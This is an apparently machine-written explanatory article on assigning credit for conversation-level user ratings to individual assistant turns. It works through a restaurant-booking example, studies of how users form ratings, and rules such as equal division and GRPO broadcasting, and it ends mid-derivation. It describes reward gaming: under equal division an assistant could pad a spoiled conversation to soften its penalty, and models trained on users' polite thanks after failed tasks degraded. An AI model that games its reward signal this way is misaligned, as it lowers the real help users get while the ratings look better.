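# Assigning credit to individual assistant turns from sparse conversation-level user feedback

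## The task of dividing one rating among many turns

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. Developers of AI assistants face it whenever they train on conversation-level feedback, which is a single rating, reaction or complaint about a whole conversation. For example, a user has perhaps a dozen exchanges with an assistant over ten minutes, then presses thumbs-down or writes one annoyed sentence. The assistant did many separate things in that time, some of them well. Training ought to strengthen the good ones and weaken the bad ones, so someone has to decide which were which.

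Often the only feedback is a rating of the whole conversation. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) lists therapy, education and companionship as settings where people judge only the session. The recorded conversations it uses average 159 turns, and each conversation has one survey answer about how pleasant it felt. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a one-question survey in the programming tool Claude Code, "How is Claude doing this session?", though Anthropic does not train its models on the answers.

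Credit goes to assistant turns. An assistant turn is everything the assistant says or does between two user messages, including tool calls (requests to other software, such as a booking system). Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) divide conversations the same way in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, since an assistant may send several messages and use several tools before handing control back to the user.

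### How feedback changes an assistant

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with the example of a thermostat that switches a heater on or off and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many trials, it settles on switching that earns more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation. For an assistant, the policy is the language model itself, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply.

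Developers have no direct way to measure how good a reply is, so they usually build a reward model, a second model that learns from people's preferences between replies and then scores new replies. In the standard method, they first teach a language model to follow requests, then collect preferences and train the reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write replies, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model based on the scores.

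The adjustment is typically a policy gradient step. For each thing the model did, the trainer supplies a number. A positive number makes that action more probable in the same situation, a negative one makes it less probable, and a larger number moves the probability further. For a conversation, the step is a sum over the turns of

(number for the turn) × (the change in the model that makes this turn more probable).

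Credit assignment comes down to the number in the first bracket.

Lambert lists several candidates for it. The simplest is the return, which is the total reward of the conversation. When a user leaves only one rating, at the end, the return is that rating. Another candidate is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a turn is than the assistant's average turn at that point. It depends on the value of a point in the conversation, which is the return expected from there onward if the assistant carries on as it usually does. The advantage of a turn is the expected return once the assistant has made that turn, minus the value just before it.

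On average, the return and the advantage update the model in the same direction, but the raw return is noisier because each turn's credit also reflects the luck and errors of all the other turns. The advantage has the lowest variance in theory, if it can be computed accurately. The noise would average out with unlimited ratings, but ratings are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

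Ordinary preference training does not have to divide a reward among turns, because each reward applies to one whole reply. The prompts come from a fixed collection, so a reply does not affect the next prompt. In a conversation, however, each assistant turn affects the user's next message and, through it, every later turn.

### A restaurant booking

Suppose a user wants a table at a cheap restaurant in the centre on Tuesday. The assistant asks for the details, and the user gives them. The assistant then enters Thursday in the booking form without mentioning the day, and the user tells it to go ahead. It lists restaurants, books the one the user picks, and reads out the confirmation. The user hears "Thursday" and objects. The assistant apologises and rebooks for Tuesday, and the user leaves a rating of −1.

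Suppose that users rate such conversations 0 when the assistant makes no error, −1 when it makes an error and corrects it, and −1.5 when it leaves the error uncorrected. Suppose also that the assistant gets the day wrong in 20% of these conversations, the confirmation always reveals the error, and the assistant then corrects it half the time. The assistant does everything else the same way every time.

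A conversation with a fault has an expected rating of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −1.25, and one without a fault gets 0. The value at the start is the average over both, 0.2 × (−1.25) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.25.

| Turn | What the assistant does | What the user does next | Expected rating after the turn | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the details | Gives them, Tuesday included | −0.25 | 0 |
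| 2 | Silently records Thursday | Tells it to go ahead | −1.25 | −1 |
| 3 | Lists restaurants | Picks one | −1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | Books the table | Asks for the confirmation | −1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | Reads out the confirmation | Objects | −1.25 | 0 |
| 6 | Apologises and rebooks | Leaves a rating of −1 | −1 | +0.25 |

Turn 2 is the faulty turn because it introduced the error. Turn 5 revealed the error, and turn 6 repaired it. Turns 5 and 6 are easy to mistake for the faulty turn because the user objected right after turn 5 and gave the bad rating right after turn 6, but had cheerfully told the assistant to go ahead after turn 2.

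Blaming the wrong turn can make the assistant worse. If training lowered the fault rate from 20% to 10%, the expected rating would rise from −0.25 to −0.125. If training blamed turn 6 instead, and the assistant stopped repairing its errors, the expected rating would fall to 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.30. Blaming turn 5 would be worse, and the ratings might not show it. If the assistant stopped reading out confirmations, users would discover the wrong day at the restaurant door, quite possibly after leaving a good rating.

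An advantage of zero in the table means that a turn was no better or worse than usual for this assistant, and its usual behavior may be poor. Turn 4 booked the wrong day but still gets zero, because this assistant never checks the form against the user's own words before booking, as a more careful one would. Turn 5 gets zero because the assistant always reads out the confirmation. If it sometimes skipped that step and left errors unrepaired, reading out the confirmation after an error would earn positive credit.

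### One equation and six unknowns

All of those numbers came from facts that a trainer does not normally have: the fault rate, the repair rate and the way users rate. What the trainer has is a transcript and a −1. Write r₁ to r₆ for the turn-level rewards, that is, for numbers that express how good each turn was. The user has supplied one equation:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆ = −1

A conversation with T turns has T unknown contributions and one observed sum. Whatever values are chosen for T − 1 of the contributions, the remaining one can be set to match the rating, so infinitely many divisions fit it exactly. In the example, the rating of −1 could be divided as −1/6 for each of the six turns, −1 for turn 2 alone, −1 for the apology alone, or −1.5 for turn 2 and +0.5 for turn 6. The last division matches how the example's ratings are produced, since a fault subtracts 1.5 and a repair adds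 0.5.

The table credits turn 6 with +0.25 because that is the value of the repair compared with what this assistant does on average. Compared with no repair, the value is +0.5, but the assistant makes the repair half the time. For the same reason, the six advantages add up to −0.75 and not −1: the expected rating was already −0.25 before the conversation began, and the advantages account only for the difference. Both figures for turn 6 are correct, but its credit is undefined until the comparison is specified. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, makes the general point that a different reference action, or a different assumption about how the conversation continues afterwards, defines a different quantity.

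The equation also assumes that a rating is a sum. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes a common structural assumption that each step has a reward, which depends only on the situation and the action, and that these rewards add up approximately to the final score. If "the situation" in a conversation includes everything said so far, any rating can be written as an exact sum by assigning all of it to the final turn and zero to the others, so additivity alone rules nothing out. It becomes restrictive only when the rule that scores turns must also be simple or must treat similar turns alike.

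Each rated conversation gives one equation relating its rating to the unknown scores of its turns. More conversations add more equations, but also more unknowns, because few turns recur word for word. If a single rule scores similar turns alike across thousands of conversations, the equations begin to constrain each other. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards over a whole run and showed how it can estimate the individual rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, proved that learning is possible even from one "good" or "bad" label per run, when the labels follow a model of a known form. They argue that this setting is closer to practice than a reward at every step, because people find it easier to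 judge a whole drive by a self-driving car than each movement of the wheel. Both results are theoretical and depend on assumptions about how the scores arise, which real users' ratings may not satisfy.

### From games to conversations

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. A chess program that wins has made dozens of moves, and the win alone doesn't show which ones were good. The problem is called "temporal" because the decisions form a sequence in time, with the result at the end. Most real tasks take a long time to finish, and feedback comes late with little indication of its cause, so it is difficult to tell how much of a success was due to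 luck.

Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit with a small example. An agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only its first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. The later choices don't affect the outcome, even though they are closer to the reward. Similarly, turns 3, 4 and 5 of the restaurant booking are closer to the rating but don't affect it.

Dividing a rating among turns is harder in conversation partly because the user reacts to what the assistant says. A model solving a mathematics problem works alone and can restart from any line of its solution, but a user cannot be returned to an earlier point in a conversation, and even a willing user would not answer in quite the same words. Zhang counts unpredictable user replies among the reasons why techniques developed for mathematical reasoning do not carry over unchanged. Turns also serve different purposes,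 such as asking a clarifying question, making a database entry or apologising. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single final reward gives the same credit to useful questions, errors and later repair.

Users may also leave out part of what they want, discover it only when the assistant asks, or change their minds. Zhao and colleagues count a changed goal as a sign of friction, but note that its cause may lie outside the conversation. If the restaurant user had said Thursday at first and realised only on hearing the confirmation that Tuesday would suit better, turns 3 to 6 could have been the same word for word, and so could the rating, even though no turn was at fault.

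Finally, everyone involved sees only part of what happened. For the assistant, Zhang distinguishes a decision error, where it had the information and chose badly, from an information gap, where it lacked the information and could not have obtained it. If the user had typed "Thursday" by mistake, the assistant would have been right to record Thursday, however badly the conversation ended. A third case is an action taken to gather information, which may be correct even when it brings no immediate benefit.

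The user sees even less, because the booking form is invisible to them until turn 5. We can repeat the table's arithmetic without the tool call, for an observer who reads only the messages the user could read. Through the end of turn 4, that observer has no reason to suspect anything and expects −0.25. On reading "Thursday" in turn 5, the observer lowers that expectation to −1.25. The whole loss of 1 is now assigned to turn 5, and turn 2 gets none.

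Besides moving credit to the wrong turn, hidden facts can make it impossible to tell whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves that this can happen even when the text, the action and the outcome are all known. Suppose half of all users are in a hurry, the transcript doesn't show which ones, and the assistant, using some signal missing from the log, always sends short replies to hurried users and long replies to the rest. Everyone is satisfied. It might be that long replies would satisfy anybody and short ones only hurried users, in which case giving everyone long replies instead of short ones would raise the share of satisfied users from 50% to 100%. Or it might be that short replies would satisfy anybody and long ones only unhurried users, in which case the same change would lower the share from 100% to 50%. The logs are identical in both cases, so more logs wouldn't help. Recording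 who was in a hurry wouldn't help either, because no hurried user ever got a long reply and no unhurried user got a short one. Someone would have to send some users the other kind of reply and see whether they were satisfied.

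## Judging what an end-of-conversation rating reflects

The restaurant example assumed a fixed formula for ratings, but real users follow no known formula. They reduce what they remember of a conversation's turns to one number. To assign credit to individual turns from that number, a trainer has to know at least roughly how users arrive at it.

Researchers have considered whether the overall rating reflects the average of the user's impressions of the turns, the worst turn, or the last one. They have also considered a rule that counts every turn but gives later ones more weight. Psychologists also describe a peak-end effect, in which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. *Does network quality matter?* (2018), a field study of mobile phone users, treats the worst moment as the peak.

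Suppose the restaurant user had scored each turn from 1 to 5 as it happened. Nothing looked wrong in the first four turns, so each gets a 5. Turn 5, where the user hears "Thursday", gets a 1, and the quick repair in turn 6 gets a 4.

| Rule | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 4) / 6 | 4.2 |
| Later turns weigh more (weights 1 to 6) | (5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 5 + 24) / 21 | 3.8 |
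| Last turn | 4 | 4 |
| Peak and end, equally weighted | (1 + 4) / 2 | 2.5 |
| Worst turn | 1 | 1 |

Depending on the rule, the same six turns rate anywhere from very good to terrible. A single conversation isn't enough to tell which rule a user follows, because an overall score of 4 would fit the first three rows about equally well. Identifying the rule takes many conversations in which someone has scored both the individual turns and the whole conversation.

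### How far an average goes

The best result for averaging turn scores comes from *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 25 people acted as an AI search assistant for 51 users, who brought their own questions, producing 1,131 conversations in Chinese. After each conversation, the user scored every turn and then the conversation as a whole. The researchers paired conversations by the same user, one satisfactory overall and one not, and tried to identify the better one from the turn scores. Using an equally weighted average of the user's own turn scores, they were correct for 86–88% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

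However, the design favours the average. Users judged the whole conversation right after going through its turns one by one, which may have led them to count turns they would otherwise have forgotten. The conversations also had only about three assistant turns each, and with so few turns, the average, the worst turn and the last turn often predict similar overall ratings.

Averaging turn scores was much less accurate when the scores came from outside annotators instead of users. The annotators read the conversations and tried to put themselves in the user's place, but averaging their scores identified the right conversation only 65–68% of the time. Where users and annotators disagreed most, the users' most common complaint was that answers were too short to be useful. Developers will usually have to get turn scores from an annotator or a model, so the lower figure is more realistic for training.

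Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) of Amazon, in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, tested whether average turn scores predict users' ratings of conversations with the voice assistant Alexa. Ten users pursued 40 goals, such as choosing a recipe and adding its ingredients to a shopping list, and gave 1,042 end-of-session ratings from 1 to 5. A model trained on annotators' judgments scored the turns, and the average of those scores was the best single predictor of the user's rating. Adding it raised the accuracy of predicting whether users were satisfied or dissatisfied from 68% to 79%. But the correlation with the full five-point rating rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, which leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation in ratings unexplained.

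A follow-up paper, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), dropped the assumption that all turns count equally. Its example is a cab booking. The assistant asks for a pick-up time (score 5), then asks the user to confirm a $50 ride (score 5). The user says to cancel, but the assistant books the cab and charges the card (score 1). The turn scores average 3.7, but the overall rating is 1.

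A neural network trained on Alexa conversations learned to predict turn scores and the overall rating together, and to set a weight for each turn. The conversations came from a collection of 3,129 that users had rated and experts had scored turn by turn. The network's predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the earlier method with averaged scores. It gave failed turns more weight than successful ones.

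This is weaker evidence for unequal weights than it appears, because the margins of error (±0.06) overlap and the network differed from the earlier method in more than its weights. In a sample conversation of 12 turns, the learned weights ranged only from 0.073 to 0.090, while equal weights would be 0.083 each. The network was therefore much closer to averaging the turns than to picking out the worst one, although it also used the whole conversation through a separate route.

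### The pull of the ending

Evidence from web search suggests that people give extra weight to what happened last, an effect called recency. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) cites user studies that found this effect in satisfaction with search sessions. In one comparison of session measures, those that accounted for recency correlated best with satisfaction.

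In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had 32 crowdworkers judge 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five workers read each conversation and scored three of the recommender's replies, then judged the whole conversation on a new page and could not go back. The relevance of the replies correlated with the overall impression at 0.56, and a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced that impression more than the earlier turns did. About 11% of the workers' comments mentioned success at the end.

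Chu and colleagues, by contrast, got the best predictions when they gave early turns more weight than later ones. But weighting turns by position added only about one percentage point of accuracy when users had scored the turns themselves.

Timing may account for some of the disagreement. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) draws on psychology experiments in which people gave extra weight to what came first and what came last, with the last counting more when they judged immediately. *Does network quality matter?* notes that the peak-end effect applies less when people judge long after the experience. The restaurant user might weigh the apology heavily when rating immediately but hardly remember it a week later.

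The film result also has a simpler explanation. The last turn may matter because it settles whether the user got what they came for, not because it is fresh in memory. In the same study, task completion correlated with the overall impression at 0.83, well above the correlation for any score of single replies. None of these experiments separates the two explanations, and nobody seems to have tested the peak-end rule directly on conversations with assistants.

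### Fatal turns

A fatal turn is a single turn that makes the whole conversation defective. The term comes from Amazon's Alexa team, whose paper *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about a package. The user asks where the package is and gets an answer. The user then asks what is in it, and the assistant replies that it is having trouble accessing the information. Finally, the user asks for a notification, and the assistant gives an arrival time. An automatic scorer assigned the three turns defect probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01. If a conversation counts as defective at 0.5 or above, both the average (0.27) and the last turn's score (0.01) are below the threshold, so using either one would miss the fatal turn.

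Averaging the turns' defect probabilities misses fatal turns because good turns dilute a bad one, especially in long conversations. If one of T turns is certainly defective and the rest are fine, the average is 1/T, which is 0.5 for two turns, 0.17 for six and 0.01 for a hundred.

Komma and colleagues had expert annotators rate 3,569 Alexa conversations and set aside 714 of them to test ways of combining automatic turn scores into one verdict on whether a conversation was defective. They added 105 conversations about shopping, which the training data did not cover. The figures below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a method catches most defective conversations and raises few false alarms.

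| Method | 714 familiar conversations | 105 shopping conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Later turns weigh more | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Last turn | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Either the average or the last turn is over the threshold | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on ratings of whole conversations | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The average caught only 54% of the defective conversations in the larger set. The last turn did better there but ranked last on the shopping conversations, so its success seems to depend on the kind of task. Komma and colleagues did not test the worst turn as a rule of its own, but their trained model does something similar. It represents each turn as a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across the conversation, so one extreme turn stands out however many ordinary turns surround it. The model's lead over the best simple rule grew with the length of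 the conversation, although only 30 of the test conversations had seven turns or more.

Relying on the worst turn alone would cause the opposite mistake. In another of their examples, a user asks for the Giants' score and hears about the New York football team. The user explains that they meant the San Francisco baseball team, and the assistant gives the right information. Komma and colleagues count the conversation as a good one despite the wrong first reply. An error seems to be fatal when the user never gets what they needed or when the harm is hard to undo, as with the $50 charge for the cab. The annotators' ratings fit this reading, since they correlated at 0.86 with whether the user's goals were completed and at only 0.45 with the user's apparent mood. By the same test, recording Thursday is fatal if the restaurant user arrives on Tuesday to find no table, but only a nuisance if turn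 6 corrects it.

Those ratings came from experts reading transcripts, and users may be more forgiving. In an example conversation from Bodigutla and colleagues, the assistant fails to book a restaurant and suggests no alternative, but the user still rates the conversation 4 out of 5, where their network predicted 2.3.

### Missing evidence on current assistants

Almost all of this evidence comes from older voice assistants or from people standing in for a machine, in mostly short conversations. For assistants built on language models, the closest data come from *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In its main test set, 90 users scored 6,474 assistant turns in Chinese conversations about planning meals, gifts, travel and study. The researchers remark that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, but they did not test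 how turn scores combine into an overall rating.

Turn scores proved hard to obtain without asking the user. The best automatic judge in the study had a summary of how the same user had scored other conversations, and its scores correlated with the user's at 0.36. Without that summary, the correlation for the same language model was 0.19.

*MemUse* (2026) relates session ratings from long-term conversations with AI to the assistant's memory. In 48 sessions from 16 users, ratings were about half a standard deviation higher when the assistant naturally worked something it remembered into the conversation. Continuity with earlier sessions also predicted satisfaction, so a rating may partly reflect factors outside the conversation being rated.

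No published study of current assistants appears to have asked the same users to score both the individual turns and the whole conversation, then compared rules for predicting the overall rating from the turn scores. This gap matters most for long conversations, where the rules' predictions differ most. For short conversations, the average turn score is a defensible first guess, provided that someone also checks whether a single turn left the user without what they asked for.

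### What the user can see

All of these rules combine the turns as the user experienced them. So even a trainer who knew exactly how the restaurant user forms ratings would trace the low score to turn 5, where the error became apparent.

If the user never learns of the error, the rating is misleading. Suppose half of the users with a wrong booking leave before the confirmation and rate the conversation 0, as they would a correct one. The expected rating after a fault is then 0.5 × (−1.25) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.625, and the value at the start is 0.2 × (−0.625) = −0.125. The advantage of turn 2 shrinks from −1 to −0.625 − (−0.125) = −0.5, although the fault is as harmful as before. If all users left early, recording Thursday would receive the same credit as recording Tuesday under any method of dividing the ratings.

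### Training on thanks

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens to a small language model that trains nightly on users' reactions. Each simulated day, the model attempts 30 tasks and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to learn from, and the model trains on those at night. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, called lives, lasting from 14 days to a year. The judge accepts or rejects whole attempts, so the results depend on whether the overall verdict is right, not on how it is divided among turns.

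Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to buy a product that fits a request. Before training, the model scored about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks. With a judge that knew the true outcomes, it reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In year-long lives, models that judged themselves and could see the user's words ended at an average of 5.

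As an alternative judge, Kongsilp built a separate model that receives the user's request, next move and words, but not the result. It outputs yes, no or unclear, and an attempt becomes a lesson only if the output is yes. The judge had three versions, and the table shows the first five 14-day lives with each. Kongsilp later extended the five lives with the third version to 60 days.

| Version | How it reads a reaction | Simulated user | Scores on day 14 |
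|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rates satisfaction, after training on the labels of one dataset | Reacts plainly to the outcome | Four lives at 34–59, one at 6 |
| 2 | Rates satisfaction, after training on a larger model's labels for more varied reactions | Often polite or vague | Two lives at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
| 3 | Asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and rates it only if so | Often polite or vague | Four lives at 53–60, one at 0 |

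The second version failed because the reader mistook politeness for success. In one conversation, a shopper wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader scored this as a complete success, so the model learned from a failed attempt. Each of the three lives that collapsed had learned from one to three such conversations on its first night. Kongsilp then ran five more lives with the same version and a different nightly training routine, and two still ended at 0–3.

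The third version was much better at distinguishing thanks for the effort from approval of the result. On reactions recorded in the earlier lives, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also missed more real approval and found only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for a judge that knew the outcomes. Over the 60 days, at least 90% of the lessons in the four surviving lives were sound, yet their scores declined to between 9 and 22, which Kongsilp could not explain.

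In the customer-service test, τ²-bench, the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer, played here by another language model, cannot see. The third version of the reader interpreted these customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. In one of them, the customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the assistant had not completed the task.

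In airline conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 30% of the failed tasks but only 6% of the successful ones. This may be partly because the assistant should refuse some airline requests, and in those cases the correct outcome disappoints the customer.

Over 30 days of training on customers' reactions, the larger of the two models in this test fell from completing 23% of tasks to 4%. Customers' false thanks may not explain the whole fall, because models trained on true outcomes also fell, from 23% to 13%. With three runs in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The smaller model did no worse when trained on reactions than on true outcomes. The difference is clear only for the larger model on airline tasks, where it completed 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on reactions.

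Kongsilp also compared 97 of the WebShop lives over their first 14 days and found a rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures among a life's lessons and its score on day 14. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Without the lives whose judge knew the true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

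The first night gives a cleaner comparison because all lives start from about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

A large assistant that trains on millions of ratings may well not collapse after one bad lesson. The experiments used very small models and simulated users, and in WebShop the models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, a habit that a few bad examples could easily undo. Kongsilp also designed the third version after seeing the second fail, and its instructions included a near copy of one of the misleading farewells. The visibility problem applies to models of any size, however, because customers can't take into account information they don't have when they thank the assistant.

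### What to log and ask first

Before attributing a rating to any turn, a trainer needs some facts that are easy to log at the time and hard to recover later. One is how soon after the last message the user gave the rating, and whether that was before or after the result. If the user gave it seconds after turn 6, the apology probably had extra influence. A rating given on Wednesday also reflects how Tuesday's dinner went, including whether the user got a table.

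It also matters which message the user attached the rating to. Many interfaces put the thumbs under individual replies, so a thumbs-down under turn 6 might be about the apology, the wrong day or the whole conversation, and a heart on a goodbye might be for everything that came before it. The interface can display the question "Is this about this reply or the whole conversation?" Grouping ratings by user also helps, because a 4 from someone who usually gives 5 means something different from a 4 from someone who rarely goes above 3. Chu and colleagues compared conversations only within the same user for this reason.

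The trainer also needs to know whether the user could have known the result. For every tool call, the log should include what the assistant did and whether the user saw the outcome before rating. Kongsilp advises trusting a verdict only where the user can check the result, and not learning from unclear reactions. If the log doesn't show whether the user saw the outcome, the interface can ask, "Have you been able to check the booking?" If the user says no, a good rating may still be evidence that the assistant was quick and pleasant, but the trainer has to compare the booking with the user's own words to find out whether turn 2 recorded the right day.

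## Applying simple rules: equal shares, the last turn, recent turns

The simplest way to divide a rating among turns is a fixed formula that ignores what anyone said. If R is the rating and T is the number of assistant turns, the restaurant booking has R = −1 and T = 6. The table shows the results of four such formulas for this booking, with the advantages from the first section in the bottom row for comparison.

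| Rule | Credit for turn t | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | R / T | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Broadcasting | R | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Last turn | R for turn T, 0 for the others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Recent turns | R × 0.5^(T − t), scaled to add up to R | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.51 |
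| Advantage | Expected rating after the turn, minus the value before it | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

All four rules give a negative score to turn 6, which repaired the error. Only broadcasting gives turn 2 the correct score of −1, but it also gives −1 to every other turn.

Equal division and broadcasting differ only in scale as long as all conversations have the same number of turns. When lengths vary, dividing by the number of turns changes the training goal from the rating to the rating per turn. An assistant that has already annoyed a user can then improve its score by prolonging the conversation, since a rating of −1 becomes −1/6 per turn over six turns but only −1/12 over twelve. This division can be easy to miss in a training formula. The one in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns the final reward to every response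 but then averages over the turns of each run, which amounts to equal division.

### The last turn

Last-turn credit can arise by default when a trainer treats a thumbs-down under the latest reply as feedback on that reply alone. In the booking example, the apology gets −1, and turn 2, where the assistant entered the wrong day, gets 0. More data does not help, because turn 2 gets 0 in every conversation. The assistant keeps recording the wrong day 20% of the time, and training can only change how it ends conversations.

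Training on many conversations can treat the repair more favorably than the single −1 suggests. Users give −1.5 when the assistant leaves the error uncorrected, so if the data include both endings, training penalizes the repair less than leaving the error uncorrected. If every faulty conversation in the data ends in a repair, training has no uncorrected errors to compare it with and makes repairs less likely.

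### Recent turns

The idea of giving recent actions more credit comes from experiments where people trained software by pressing keys. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. In one task, the program drove a simulated car out of a valley, acting about every 150 milliseconds. People can't react that fast, so by the time the trainer pressed a key, the program had already taken other actions.

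TAMER treats each key press as aimed at a single action and calculates how probable it is that each recent action was the target. Let f(x) be the probability density of a reaction delay of x seconds. An action that began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it gets the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b.

The credits of all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone ruled out delays shorter than 0.2 seconds and, for the car, treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

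Nineteen people used the method to train programs for the car. On average, their programs did better over the first five attempts than a standard reinforcement learning program tuned for twenty attempts. The standard program then caught up.

But TAMER assumes an attentive trainer who judges each action as it happens, taking its long-term effects into account. Such a trainer has already done most of the credit assignment, and the formula only corrects for reaction time. Knox and Stone left two cases to future work: behaviour that the trainer cannot see, and results that arrive late. The restaurant user faces both, because they cannot see the booking form and only discover the wrong day three turns later.

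The formula also measures delay in seconds. Another delay curve in the paper has an average delay of 0.56 seconds and places over 99% of the credit within two seconds. In a chat with half a minute between turns, it would assign nearly all the credit to the last turn. Halving the credit for each earlier turn keeps the shape of the curve, but the reason for that shape no longer applies, since an end-of-conversation rating isn't a delayed reaction to one particular turn.

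Reinforcement learning uses a similar formula, but to reduce the noise that later events add to the credit of early turns. A trainer picks a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and credits turn t with γ^(T − t) × R. With γ = 0.9, turn 2 gets −0.66 and turn 6 gets −1, so an error gets less blame the longer it stays hidden.

### Broadcasting in GRPO

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used training method that broadcasts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems as a cheaper variant of an earlier method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the value at each point. GRPO has no critic. It makes the model answer the same question several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*) and compares the results. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the credit for answer i as

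Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is the reward of that answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same Aᵢ. In a conversation, every token of every assistant turn gets it.

Suppose ten users make the same restaurant request, and the assistant makes errors and repairs at exactly its usual rates. The mean rating is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.51.

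| Conversations | Rating | Rating minus mean | Credit for every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 without a fault | 0 | +0.25 | +0.49 |
| 1 with a fault and a repair | −1 | −0.75 | −1.46 |
| 1 with a fault and no repair | −1.5 | −1.25 | −2.44 |

GRPO compares conversations with each other but does not distinguish between turns within a conversation. *AgentOPSD* (2026) illustrates this with two successful runs, one decided by a single turn and the other making steady progress throughout. Because the outcomes are the same, GRPO gives every turn in both runs the same credit.

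Real users also don't repeat a conversation ten times. A developer can instead have a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) repeat it, or group similar requests from different users. When a group includes different users, a conversation's rating may fall below the group's mean only because its user rates strictly.

### Why broadcasting is right on average

Broadcasting gives turn 1 negative credit when a conversation goes badly and positive credit when it goes well. The assistant asks for the details in the same way in all ten conversations, and its credits for doing so (third column of the table) add up to 8 × 0.25 − 0.75 − 1.25 = 0. At turn 2, recording Tuesday earns a total of +2 over eight conversations, and recording Thursday earns −2 over two.

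At turn 6, repairing the error gets −0.75 and leaving it gets −1.25. Both numbers are negative, but training pushes harder against leaving the error. Because the two responses compete for the same probability, the repair becomes more likely.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO step by step from the policy gradient, and one step of their derivation explains why this works in general. In a given situation s, the probabilities π(a|s) of all possible turns a add up to 1, so training cannot raise them all. If the trainer adds the same number b to the credit of every possible turn, the average update stays the same:

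Σ π(a|s) × b × ∇log π(a|s) = b × ∇Σ π(a|s) = b × ∇1 = 0.

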